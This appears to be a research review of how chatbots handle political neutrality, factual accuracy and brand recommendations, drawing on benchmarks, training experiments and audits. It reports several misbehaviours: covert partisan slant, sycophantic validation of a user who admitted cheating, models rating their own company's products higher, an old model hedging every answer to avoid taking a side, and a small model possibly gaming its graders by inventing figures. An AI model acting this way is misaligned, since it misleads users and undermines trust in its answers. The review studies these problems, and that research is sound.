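The press coverage led with a much worse number. According to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. About 36% of election answers contained a factual error. Across all topics, roughly 22% of answers failed on neutrality and 15% cited foreign state-controlled media. Even if no answer failed in more than one way, these add up to only about 73%. Either election answers must have been much worse than average on neutrality or sourcing, or the 90% also counts other weak sources, such as commercial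 sources, which appeared in over 45% of all answers.

### What four models can establish

Across the four models, neutrality has a correlation of 0.05 with accuracy and 0.91 with source quality. Four models are too few to establish that neutral models are no more accurate than slanted ones, or that they choose better sources.

If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so chance alone will produce a correlation of at least 0.91, positive or negative, about 9% of the time. The usual 5% significance test requires a correlation of at least 0.95 in either direction. The weak correlation of 0.05 is no more informative, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.96.

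The correlation of 0.05 between neutrality and accuracy changes greatly when a single model is left out. It becomes −0.81 without Grok and +0.62 without GPT-5.5. Measuring accuracy by the share of false claims, instead of the share of answers with an error, changes the correlation to −0.28. The comparison of neutrality with consistency was hard to interpret even with ten models.

The source score also has problems. Goldfarb and colleagues found that their grader's rank correlation with experts was 0.76 for individual sources but only 0.37 for the overall sourcing of an answer. The score is based only on the type of source and state control, so a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper might score well. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard found such sites in 48.2% of 168 election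 answers from seven chatbots, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

Slant can also change while the sources stay largely the same. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of past chats on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary and the shift is small, but they suggest that better sources alone may not make an answer neutral.

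Good sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Forum AI said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to hide factual errors. Claude fits that description, but Grok had the weakest sources and the most answers with errors. Across all four models, the correlation between source quality and accuracy is only −0.31.

Wilde and colleagues collected roughly 12,500 answers but report only an average for each model. They could learn much more by checking whether a model's neutral answers contain fewer errors than its slanted ones. Comparing answers from the same model would remove the differences between companies.

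### High pass rates and one-sided failures

Claude and Gemini passed the neutrality test at similar rates, 82.2% and 83.0%, but about 93% of Claude's directional failures leaned left, compared with 83% of Gemini's. Grok's pass rate was less than five points below GPT-5.5's, but its failures mostly leaned right.

If a model's mistakes were random, about half would favour each side. When mistakes are one-sided, they steadily push a user who reads many answers towards that side, even if most answers are neutral. For GPT-5.5, a quarter of all answers failed, and about 94% of the directional failures leaned left.

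Forum AI says that this pattern "hardened" on election prompts. It did for Claude, whose directional failures all leaned left, and for Gemini, 90% of whose failures did. But 92% of ChatGPT's failures leaned left, slightly less than its overall share, and 76% of Grok's leaned right, compared with about 81% overall.

These ratios depend on judgements of lean, the least reliable of the neutrality judgements, on which the experts' agreement was 0.65. Random grading errors would pull the ratios towards an even split, so they can't explain ratios this lopsided. Grading rules that were stricter about left-leaning answers could at least partly explain them, and outsiders can't rule this out because the company keeps its full flowcharts private. The grader doesn't call every failure left-leaning, though, since it found the opposite lean in Grok.

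Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Forum AI also charges a monthly fee to assess AI systems and supplies data that developers can use for training. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company, and some of its experts are paid or hold shares. Alarming results may attract customers, but the developers that Forum AI grades are also potential customers, so its incentives are mixed.

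NewsBench's experts come from both parties, which gives some protection against partisan rules. The company behind it has a good reason to withhold its prompts, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. But this doesn't justify hiding the rules, and Anthropic published its own. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the data behind NewsBench.

### When neutrality and truth conflict

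An answer can look neutral but be wrong if it treats a question that evidence has settled as open. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to journalists' respectable habit of presenting both sides so that readers can decide, which becomes a problem when they apply it to facts. One of its examples of false balance presents Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii as only his claim, which people may accept because nobody has disproved it.

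Whether such an answer counts as neutral depends on the measure. Its OvertonScore could go up, because people who deny the fact would feel represented. It would fail NewsBench for false equivalence, so a model can't improve its neutrality score there by being less truthful in this way. Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only disputes about values. The drawback of NewsBench's approach is that somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and its own experts often disagreed about individual claims.

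*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution from users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical, and found that none of the models retreated into false balance. When the user was sceptical, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus on climate change, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. These results rely mainly on counting certain kinds of phrases, and all three models are far weaker than current chatbots.

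*Just Asking Questions* (2025), a study of conspiracy theories, likewise found that chatbots mostly countered false claims with facts. The exception was an old version of Grok in "Fun Mode", which often presented both sides.

Neutrality and accuracy can also support each other. Suppose a user asks why the government doubled income tax, when it actually raised the rate by two percentage points. An answer that accepts the premise is inaccurate and favours the government's critics. Correcting the figure and then explaining the rise makes the answer more accurate and more neutral. If the model also argues that the rise was justified, it overcorrects and favours the government.

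Some factual errors also favour one side. When users asked how childcare costs in the United States compare with those abroad, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the country is. Correcting those numbers would also reduce the slant.

An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still be slanted in what it includes. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on accuracy and 74.8% on neutrality, as one would expect if much of its slant comes from which facts it selects and how it frames them. Better fact-checking would do little to reduce that kind of slant.

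### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. On honesty, he argues that some false claims, such as denial of climate change, are more common on the far right. A model that gave such claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less honest.

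This can explain a lean on questions that evidence settles, but not on abortion or gun rights, where people who accept the same facts still disagree. On those topics Hagendorff relies more on harmlessness, which he says reflects progressive values. His conclusion then depends on which values developers train into a model, and they could choose others.

His main evidence about honesty is an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They tested all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four sets of facts, including science questions and everyday common sense. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning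 statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

The models can't have learned this directly from the training facts. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. They also trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words, to check whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style. Style might explain the result for one of the four datasets but not for the rest. They did not determine the cause.

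The results by topic don't fit the idea that the facts lean left. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where science and common-sense facts settle little. Their lean on climate change, where the idea should work best, didn't differ significantly from their lean on the baseline topic. On taxation and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher.

The experiment is also old. Its largest reward model had 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. Nobody seems to have repeated it with current models. Fulay and colleagues found that larger models usually leaned further left, and Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) later saw the same pattern in *Large Means Left*, when chatbots answered a German voting-advice quiz. Their result supports the finding about size, but they didn't test the effect of training for truth.

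In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), further training changed models' scores on the political quiz, but it made no difference whether the training data was political. Some of the lean that Fulay and colleagues measured may therefore be a side effect of further training in general. They could test this by training the same reward models on a task unrelated to truth and looking for the same lean.

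## Training and instructing models to be neutral

Comparing existing models is a weak way to find out whether making a model more neutral makes it worse in other ways. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 differ in size, training data and developer as well as in neutrality, and any of these could explain why one is more accurate. Researchers get stronger evidence when they make a single model more neutral, by training it further or adding instructions to its prompt, and check what else changes.

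Even then, changing one thing about a model often changes others. If researchers reward a model for both balance and helpfulness and it improves at both, they show that the two are compatible, but not that balance made the model more helpful.

### Pairs of opposing subjects

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, set out to measure covert slant and then remove it through training. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Their test has 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of US politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model gets the same request about both subjects in a pair, for example to argue that socialism is bad and to argue that capitalism is bad. Combining the 50 pairs with five wordings and four adjectives (good, bad, right and wrong) gives 1,000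 pairs of prompts.

In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. When asked for the same kind of attack on Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

A model grader, also GPT-5.5, produces two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it reads both answers together and checks for 38 techniques of unequal treatment, such as putting scare quotes around one side's terms or hedging only the facts that one side dislikes. It then gives a verdict of no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The score is the average verdict as a percentage, presumably with "no bias" worth 100, "slight" 50 and "frequent" 0.

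For Helpfulness Consistency, the grader rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Despite its name, this score doesn't measure consistency, because a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that partially helped both.

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can do well on either one by taking a shortcut. The first shortcut is to hedge every answer. This treats both sides alike, so the model gets a high sentiment score but a low helpfulness score. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, came close to doing this. Of 23 models from four companies, it had the highest sentiment score (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness score (24.4%).

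The other shortcut is uncritical compliance, in which the model argues whatever the user asks for as forcefully as it can. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to score high on helpfulness and low on sentiment. But the sentiment grader measures differences between two answers, so a model that exaggerated equally for both sides might still score well. When the prompt began "Argue that", Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% on helpfulness and 71.0% on sentiment, higher than any other model on both. The two scores therefore seem to detect uniform caution better than uniform exaggeration.

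### A reward that multiplies balance by substance

Political Consistency Training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Phan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. They took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, kept about 500 with a clear left and right side, and wrote 1,000 training prompts.

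Half of the prompts were questions about how good or bad something is, and the reward for these depended only on how helpful the answer was. Refusals and heavy hedging lost points. The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two example answers, one while posing as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist. Both had to appear neutral and avoid false claims. Gemini then graded Qwen's answer by placing it on a five-point scale between the two examples.

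An answer at the midpoint earns 4 points for balance, an answer one step away earns 2, and an answer as slanted as either example earns 1. The grader also awards points for substance: 0 for a broken answer or a bare list of facts, 1 for an answer that avoids taking a position, and 3 for a genuine conclusion. The reward is the product of the two scores.

| Answer | No real substance | Fence-sitting | Genuine conclusion |
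|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| As slanted as an example | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the points gives an empty but balanced answer zero, whereas adding them would give it 4. This removes the first shortcut. It also means that a somewhat slanted answer with a real conclusion scores higher (6) than a perfectly balanced answer that avoids committing to one (4).

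### What the training changed

The table shows both scores, along with results on Anthropic's even-handedness dataset, which checks whether opposing requests get similar help.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency (%) | Helpfulness Consistency (%) | Even-handedness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 | Not reported |
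| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 | Not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

Qwen had the lowest score in both of the first two columns before training and the highest after it. A sentiment score of 61.5% is still closer to "slight bias" than to "no bias", so the training reduced covert slant but did not remove it.

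The result on Anthropic's dataset is the most convincing, because Phan and colleagues didn't write those prompts. Refusals fell from 4% to zero, while the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views rose slightly, from 39% to 43%, so Qwen evidently didn't become more helpful just by leaving out those views.

The training also affected questions it never covered. In a forced-choice test of US policy preferences, Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at 9.7. Another test estimates how many lives from one group a model would trade for lives from another. Between people of different political orientations, the typical imbalance fell from about 28:1 to about 5:1.

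Among the seven frontier models in the table, sentiment and helpfulness have a correlation of only about 0.26, far below the 0.754 needed for significance with seven models. Without Grok 4.1 Fast, the correlation is −0.31. Adding the two Qwen rows to all seven raises it to about 0.76, which would pass the usual test for nine separate models. But the Qwen rows are the same model before and after researchers deliberately raised both its scores, and these two points, at opposite corners of the chart, produce the higher correlation.

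The older releases that Phan and colleagues tested better show how the scores are related when nobody trains for both. Across the 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the correlation between balance and helpfulness is about 0.02, so balanced models have been neither more nor less helpful than slanted ones on these measures. But the Qwen experiment shows that a developer can train a model to be both balanced and helpful.

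### How GPT-5.5 can score 90% and 38%

GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness and 38% for Sentiment Consistency, so a developer and a critic could each quote one score to support opposite claims about its neutrality.

Much of the gap arises because the sentiment grader is stricter. Two essays of similar depth and quality pass Anthropic's test even if one has a few more caveats. The sentiment grader checks for 38 things, and a subtle difference is enough to lose half the marks. The five frontier models that took both tests rank in the same order on each, except that Claude and GPT-5.5 tie on even-handedness. But Qwen, before training, matched DeepSeek on even-handedness and scored well below it on sentiment.

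Some of the pairs are also less evenly matched than Anthropic's. One pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes, and another pairs empathy with logic. If two people's records differ, accurate accounts of how bad they are will differ too, and the grader may count that difference as bias. Nobody knows what score a careful human writer would get, so 100% may not be a sensible target.

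Results can differ even on the same dataset. Anthropic reported 95% even-handedness for Claude Opus 4.7, five points more than Phan and colleagues, who used a different grader and ran the model without Anthropic's system prompt. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Whose idea of balance the model learned

The training defines "balanced" as the midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's left-wing examples are more extreme than its right-wing ones, the midpoint leans left and Qwen learns to lean left too. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and audited the examples. They found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed clearly enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But the audit checked only whether each example leaned in the intended direction and whether the two were distinguishable, not whether they were equally far from the centre. The researchers haven't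 yet tried examples written and labelled by people, which would be a useful comparison.

Models also did all of the grading. Qwen was trained using Gemini's grades and tested using GPT-5.5's, which gives some protection against a model that has only learned to score well with one grader. When four models graded the results, Qwen's sentiment score after training ranged from 45.2% to 61.5%, and its average across the two scores was the highest with every grader. Gemini gave it a sentiment score of 56.6%, lower than GPT-5.5 did, so Qwen doesn't seem to have exploited quirks in Gemini's grading. But all the graders used the same list of 38 techniques, so their agreement can't show that the list is right.

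The training also conflicts with other definitions of neutrality. It gives the most points to an answer that reaches a verdict, even when the user only said "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". The verdict can be nuanced, but OpenAI's test might well penalise some of these verdicts, because it marks a model down for presenting political opinions as its own.

The helpfulness score also treats all requests to take a side alike. The experts whom Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed would let a model argue a case on request, but would want it to correct a loaded premise. "Argue that socialism is bad" is a request for a case, while "Tell me how bad socialism is" assumes the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% on helpfulness for the first wording and 38.9% for the second. The gap may reflect excessive caution or a sensible distinction. After training, Qwen scored about 95% on both, so the training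 may have removed a distinction that experts consider part of neutrality.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the models' answers are accurate. The helpfulness graders reward specific statistics, dates and court cases, but their instructions don't include checking whether these are true, so a 14-billion-parameter model could raise its score by inventing figures. Phan and colleagues conclude that their method preserves overall helpfulness, but they base this on their own helpfulness measure and report no tests of general knowledge, mathematics or coding.

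The prompts were also all about US or Western politics. Each conversation had a single turn, so the test can't detect drift towards the user's view. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently or tried the method on a frontier model.

### Other training experiments

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) did check general abilities after changing a model's politics. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 criteria that a grader can score separately. Two of the criteria measure how strongly an answer argues for liberal and for conservative positions. By changing the weight on those two and training three open models on the highest-scoring answers, the researchers could move the models left or right. The models also shifted on topics left out of the training, such as abortion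 and guns.

Scores for general knowledge and for following instructions stayed broadly stable, although some of the trained models did worse than the originals. The researchers had mixed in ordinary training examples to protect these abilities. Each test had only 200 questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about six points, and a small loss would be hard to detect. The researchers were also adjusting the models' average political lean, which isn't quite the same as neutrality. The experiment suggests that developers can correct a lean without greatly harming other abilities, but it can't rule out a modest loss.

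Making a model slanted is easier than undoing the slant with an instruction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers. The model then scored 49.8% for even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts. When the training labelled each answer with its slant and the test prompt asked for an unbiased answer, the score rose to 64.8%. The original model, without this training, scored 82.0% with the same request, but it refused 8.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the model trained with labels.

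Training can make answers balanced without removing what the model has learned about partisanship. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to be an assistant. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Across 84 prompts, the range of the assistant's scores on this pattern was less than a quarter of the original model's, and its answers were consistently balanced. But the assistant still had the pattern, and earlier work had found that strengthening it made the assistant write more partisan text.

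Tam concludes that the neutrality is functional and could break down if, for example, the model infers and amplifies a user's politics. That would fit the large shifts Törnberg and Schimmel saw when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. But Tam studied only one small model from 2024, and the pattern came from the assistant version, so it may mean something different in the original version.

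Training a model to take no side can backfire when people want personal advice. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that neither endorsed nor criticised what the user had done. On 1,000 statements in which users described harmful behaviour or plans, the share of answers with an explicit stance fell from 15.7% to 0.6%.

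The answers still favoured the user. They accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings more often than a second model's answers did, which the researchers had trained to consider everyone affected. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, the model said "Your feelings are valid" and did not mention the girlfriend. This is covert slant towards the person asking, and a measure that counts only stated opinions would score these answers as almost perfectly neutral.

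### What instructions can and can't change

Instructing a model costs less than training it, and developers already do it. In its system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to make the best case for a position when a user asks for one, to end with opposing perspectives, and to be cautious about sharing political opinions. Phan and colleagues tested the model with and without these instructions. With the instructions, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much, from 64.3% to 52.4%.

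Part of this apparently direct trade-off between neutrality and helpfulness follows from how the two are defined. The helpfulness grader accepts a brief caveat but marks an answer down for discussing opposing views at length. Anthropic instructs models to include opposing views at the end of every persuasive piece, so a model that follows this instruction will lose marks even if its argument is as strong as before.

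Users may not see that as a loss. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's experiment, Americans rated answers higher in quality when the models had been instructed to be neutral. The trade-off is clearest for people who want only one side, and training seems able to reduce it, since Qwen improved on both scores.

Instructions hardly change some biases. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on whether models favour themselves. In the most practical ones, the researchers posed as managers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate, a security product or a medical chatbot. The candidate had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one company's model instead of a rival's.

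Without a system prompt, these models often can't identify themselves, so the researchers could assign them an identity. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the security product 5.74 out of 7 if the product ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. The product was otherwise the same, so its quality can't explain the reversal.

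Across all 12 versions of these experiments, a randomly chosen rating of the option linked to the model's supposed identity had a 65.6% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option, though the gaps were often less than a quarter of a point. Lehr and colleagues then repeated six versions with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The bias was unchanged in five and slightly weaker in the sixth, and the overall chance was 64.9%.

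Newer models have replaced both of those tested and may respond differently. A plausible reason "Be unbiased" failed here is that it gives the model only a goal, and a rating of 5.74 doesn't look biased until someone compares it with the rating the same product would have got under another name. Anthropic's instructions, which had a clear effect, list things to do, such as adding the opposing view, and the model can check its own answer for them.

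Instructions can fail in a similar way when a model acts as a judge. Gaebler and colleagues gave three models Claude's full constitution, which discourages flattering users, and asked them to rank answers by its principles. Google's Gemma still tended to favour answers that shifted towards the user's opinion, although the other two models did not. Because the researchers scored flattery as a separate criterion, they could detect this and penalise it during training. After that training, all three models were much less likely to change their rating of a text because the user liked or disliked it.

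## Audits of the products and brands that models recommend

A recommender has to choose some options over others, so its neutrality has to concern how it chooses. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) proposes the standard of "equal rank at equal content", under which two product pages that state the same facts and differ only in brand name should rank equally. When the facts differ, the natural extension is to rank products by how well they fit the buyer's needs. For a family of six, a six-seat car should rank above a five-seat car, whatever their brands.

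Even the standard that equal products should rank equally is open to dispute. Research on recommender systems distinguishes fairness to producers, which means that no seller loses out for reasons unrelated to merit, from fairness to consumers, which means honest and varied recommendations. Ranking equal products equally mainly protects producers. Monaco and colleagues accept that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, so a buyer choosing between two identically described products may have good reason to prefer the familiar brand. A model that favors that brand could therefore advise its user well while being unfair to a new company.

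### One real brand among nine invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models lists of ten skincare products and asked for a recommendation. One product in each list had a real brand name, such as CeraVe. The other nine had invented names, and the researchers used web searches and the models themselves to check that they were unfamiliar. All ten products had the same price, ingredients, rating and number of reviews, so if brand names had no effect, a model would recommend each product about 10% of the time.

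GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese. Chu and Hou turn this into an Incumbent Advantage Index:

index = share of trials in which the real brand wins ÷ share expected with no preference

Here the index is 100% ÷ 10% = 10, where 1 would mean no preference. The index can't exceed the number of products on the list, so a score of 10 from ten products is no worse than 5 from five. All three models reached the maximum, so the index can't show which has the strongest preference.

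When Chu and Hou made a fictional product clearly better than the real one, the models chose it about 97% of the time. The researchers then improved one attribute at a time to find out how small an advantage was enough. The table shows how often the models chose the fictional brand.

| What was better | No advantage (%) | Smallest advantage (%) | Largest advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
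| Price | 3.6 | 66.8 | 81.5 |
| Number of reviews | 4.2 | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| Ingredients | 4.2 | 77.3 | 76.6 |

Chu and Hou estimate that the fictional brand would win half the time with a rating advantage of 0.075 stars, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. They interpolated linearly between their results for no advantage and for the smallest advantage they tested, which for ratings was about a tenth of a star.

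The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose the fictional brand 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5% however large the advantage became. So when a better rating was the fictional brand's only advantage, Claude chose the real brand more often than not. That may be sensible when the gap is a tenth of a star, but it is harder to defend at the largest gap.

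In another experiment, with 14,395 rankings, product details explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position on the list explained 6.5% and brand explained 1.2%. The figure for brand is an average over very different situations. Products with excellent details came first and products with poor details came near the bottom, regardless of brand. But brand mattered a great deal among products of middling quality, where the real brand had an average rank of 1.50 and a fictional one 5.62, about the middle of the list.

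The real brand also won every trial among ten identical USB-C cables or AA batteries, so the pattern isn't specific to skincare, where buyers find quality hard to judge.

### Recognised brands and popular brands

The nine rivals in that audit did not exist, and some caution about recommending an unknown company is reasonable. Monaco and colleagues tested the effect of being unknown separately from the effect of being less famous. For each of 24 shopping questions from the Italian market, they gave four models five real product pages to rank and changed the names on one page. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Perplexity's Sonar.

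The page's average rank out of five was 3.21 under its own names and 3.65 under invented ones, a drop of 0.44 places. This effect is much weaker than the one Chu and Hou found, probably because the five pages described different products, and those differences also affected the rankings. When the researchers put another real company's name on the page, a famous company did not rank measurably better than a lesser-known one, but even the lesser-known company ranked 0.19 places above an invented name.

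People usually ask a model an open question rather than give it five pages to rank, and popularity does affect which brands it mentions. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers to 80 shopping questions and found that brands in the top fifth for Google searches appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search didn't weaken the link. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. Including a short description of the buyer weakened the link somewhat, from 0.98 more answers per hundred to between 0.80 and 0.89.

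Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, studied which brands models leave out. They first used market data to list the main competitors in five categories, so that they could tell when a model omitted one. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then named up to five brands in response to a plain request such as "I am looking for a cordless drill". Each model answered 40 times per category, which produced 1,200 lists.

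The researchers use two measures. Brand Recommendation Probability is the share of lists in which a brand appears. Mean Reciprocal Rank also reflects the brand's position. It averages the brand's scores across all the lists, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 0 if the brand is absent. A brand that is first in half of the lists, third in a quarter and absent from the rest has a Brand Recommendation Probability of 0.75 and a Mean Reciprocal Rank of 0.58.

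Many large brands never appeared, including L.L.Bean in hiking jackets, Philips in coffee makers, and Craftsman and Black+Decker in drills. The limit of five names explains some of this. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi took all five places in every list of drills, so Craftsman would have scored zero even if it had come sixth every time. Cat food and cruises also each had five brands that took every place.

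Malthouse and colleagues found little evidence that models favour popular brands, which seems to contradict Monaco and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define popularity. Malthouse and colleagues used a commercial measure of how readily consumers think of a brand. Disney's cruise line scored high on this measure but almost never appeared in the models' lists, while Viking scored much lower and appeared in every one. They also found that Google searches, the measure Monaco and colleagues used, predicted a brand's prominence better than advertising, press coverage, online conversation or Wikipedia views did. Neither study can show whether public interest causes the recommendations or both reflect something else, such as good products.

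The models recommended different brands when requests described the buyer's needs. The researchers wrote 20 detailed requests for drills and 20 for hiking jackets, including one from a weekend hobbyist who is "not a professional contractor". Craftsman, which sells mainly to hobbyists, rose from 0% of lists to 35.4%, and L.L.Bean rose from 0% to 5.4%. When the requests borrowed phrases from each company's own marketing, Craftsman reached 81.3% and L.L.Bean 88.5%, so the models evidently had information about both brands.

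This is encouraging for anyone who wants recommendations to follow the buyer's needs, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose these two brands because both had scored zero, so the scores could only stay the same or rise. Nobody checked whether a Craftsman drill was the best choice for the hobbyist.

### Where in training a brand preference appears

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand in several ways. The models typically answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. The table shows how the answers changed as the question called for more judgement.

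| Request | Categories where the most common answer changed | Answers matching the brand the model itself had named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89 |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73 |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57 |
| Recommend some, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31 |

The models also moved in the same direction, from Delta to Singapore Airlines, from Chrome to Firefox and from WhatsApp to Signal. This fits the finding that fame adds little once a model recognises a brand, since Brooks and Signal are both fairly well known.

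Naming one brand and recommending another isn't a bias in itself. A knowledgeable friend might also name Nike and recommend Brooks. It is more troubling if the preference has little to do with shoes. Parikh found signs of this by testing three open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training.

The first stage, pretraining on large amounts of text, already linked the recommended brand with advice. One model from this stage completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. The next stage, in which the models learned from example answers, hardly changed their picks from a fixed list. The models then went through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. This raised the probability of picking the favoured brand over the one that models usually name by 11, 16 and 24 percentage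 points.

The pairs contained almost nothing about brands. Across 260,000 of them, the better answers named the favoured brand three times in total and the worse answers once. The same stage also changed choices unrelated to brands, raising one model's probability of choosing pesto as a sauce from 27% to 67%.

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judge which answer is better. GPT-4o had rated the pairs of answers for one of the three open models, and preference optimisation moved that model 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The evidence is partial, because Parikh queried a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the pairs, and all three open models come from one laboratory. In one of them, preference optimisation changed the underlying probabilities, but the written answers changed only at a later stage. If Parikh is right, agreement among many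 models that Brooks makes the best running shoe is weak evidence that it does, because the models may have picked up the preference from one another.

The developer's country may also affect which brands a model recommends. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with more than 2,000 questions about ten topics, such as hotels and electric cars. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American brands and places, while China's DeepSeek was more balanced. The pattern held for budget-conscious, health-minded and other kinds of user.

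### The same request in different English

It is harder to say whether a recommendation should change with the buyer's dialect than with their budget. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 restaurant requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. With each request, they gave the model the names of 100 American and 100 Indian restaurants and asked it to choose 20. They repeated this with 20 different samples of restaurants.

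Llama 3.1 70B chose 5.9 more Indian restaurants out of 20 when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the differences were about 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant difference. Language also affected product recommendations, but less consistently. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B recommended more sports, home, clothing and exercise products when the request mixed Hindi and English.

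Writing in a mixture of Hindi and English is some evidence that a person likes Indian food, so the shift toward Indian food might please the average user. But nobody had asked for it, and someone who wanted a burger would get worse advice because of how they write. Users also can't see that their writing changed the recommendations. Part of the effect may come from differences in meaning, because the requests weren't perfect translations. In one example, "Where's a good place to eat?" became a question about where to find tasty food.

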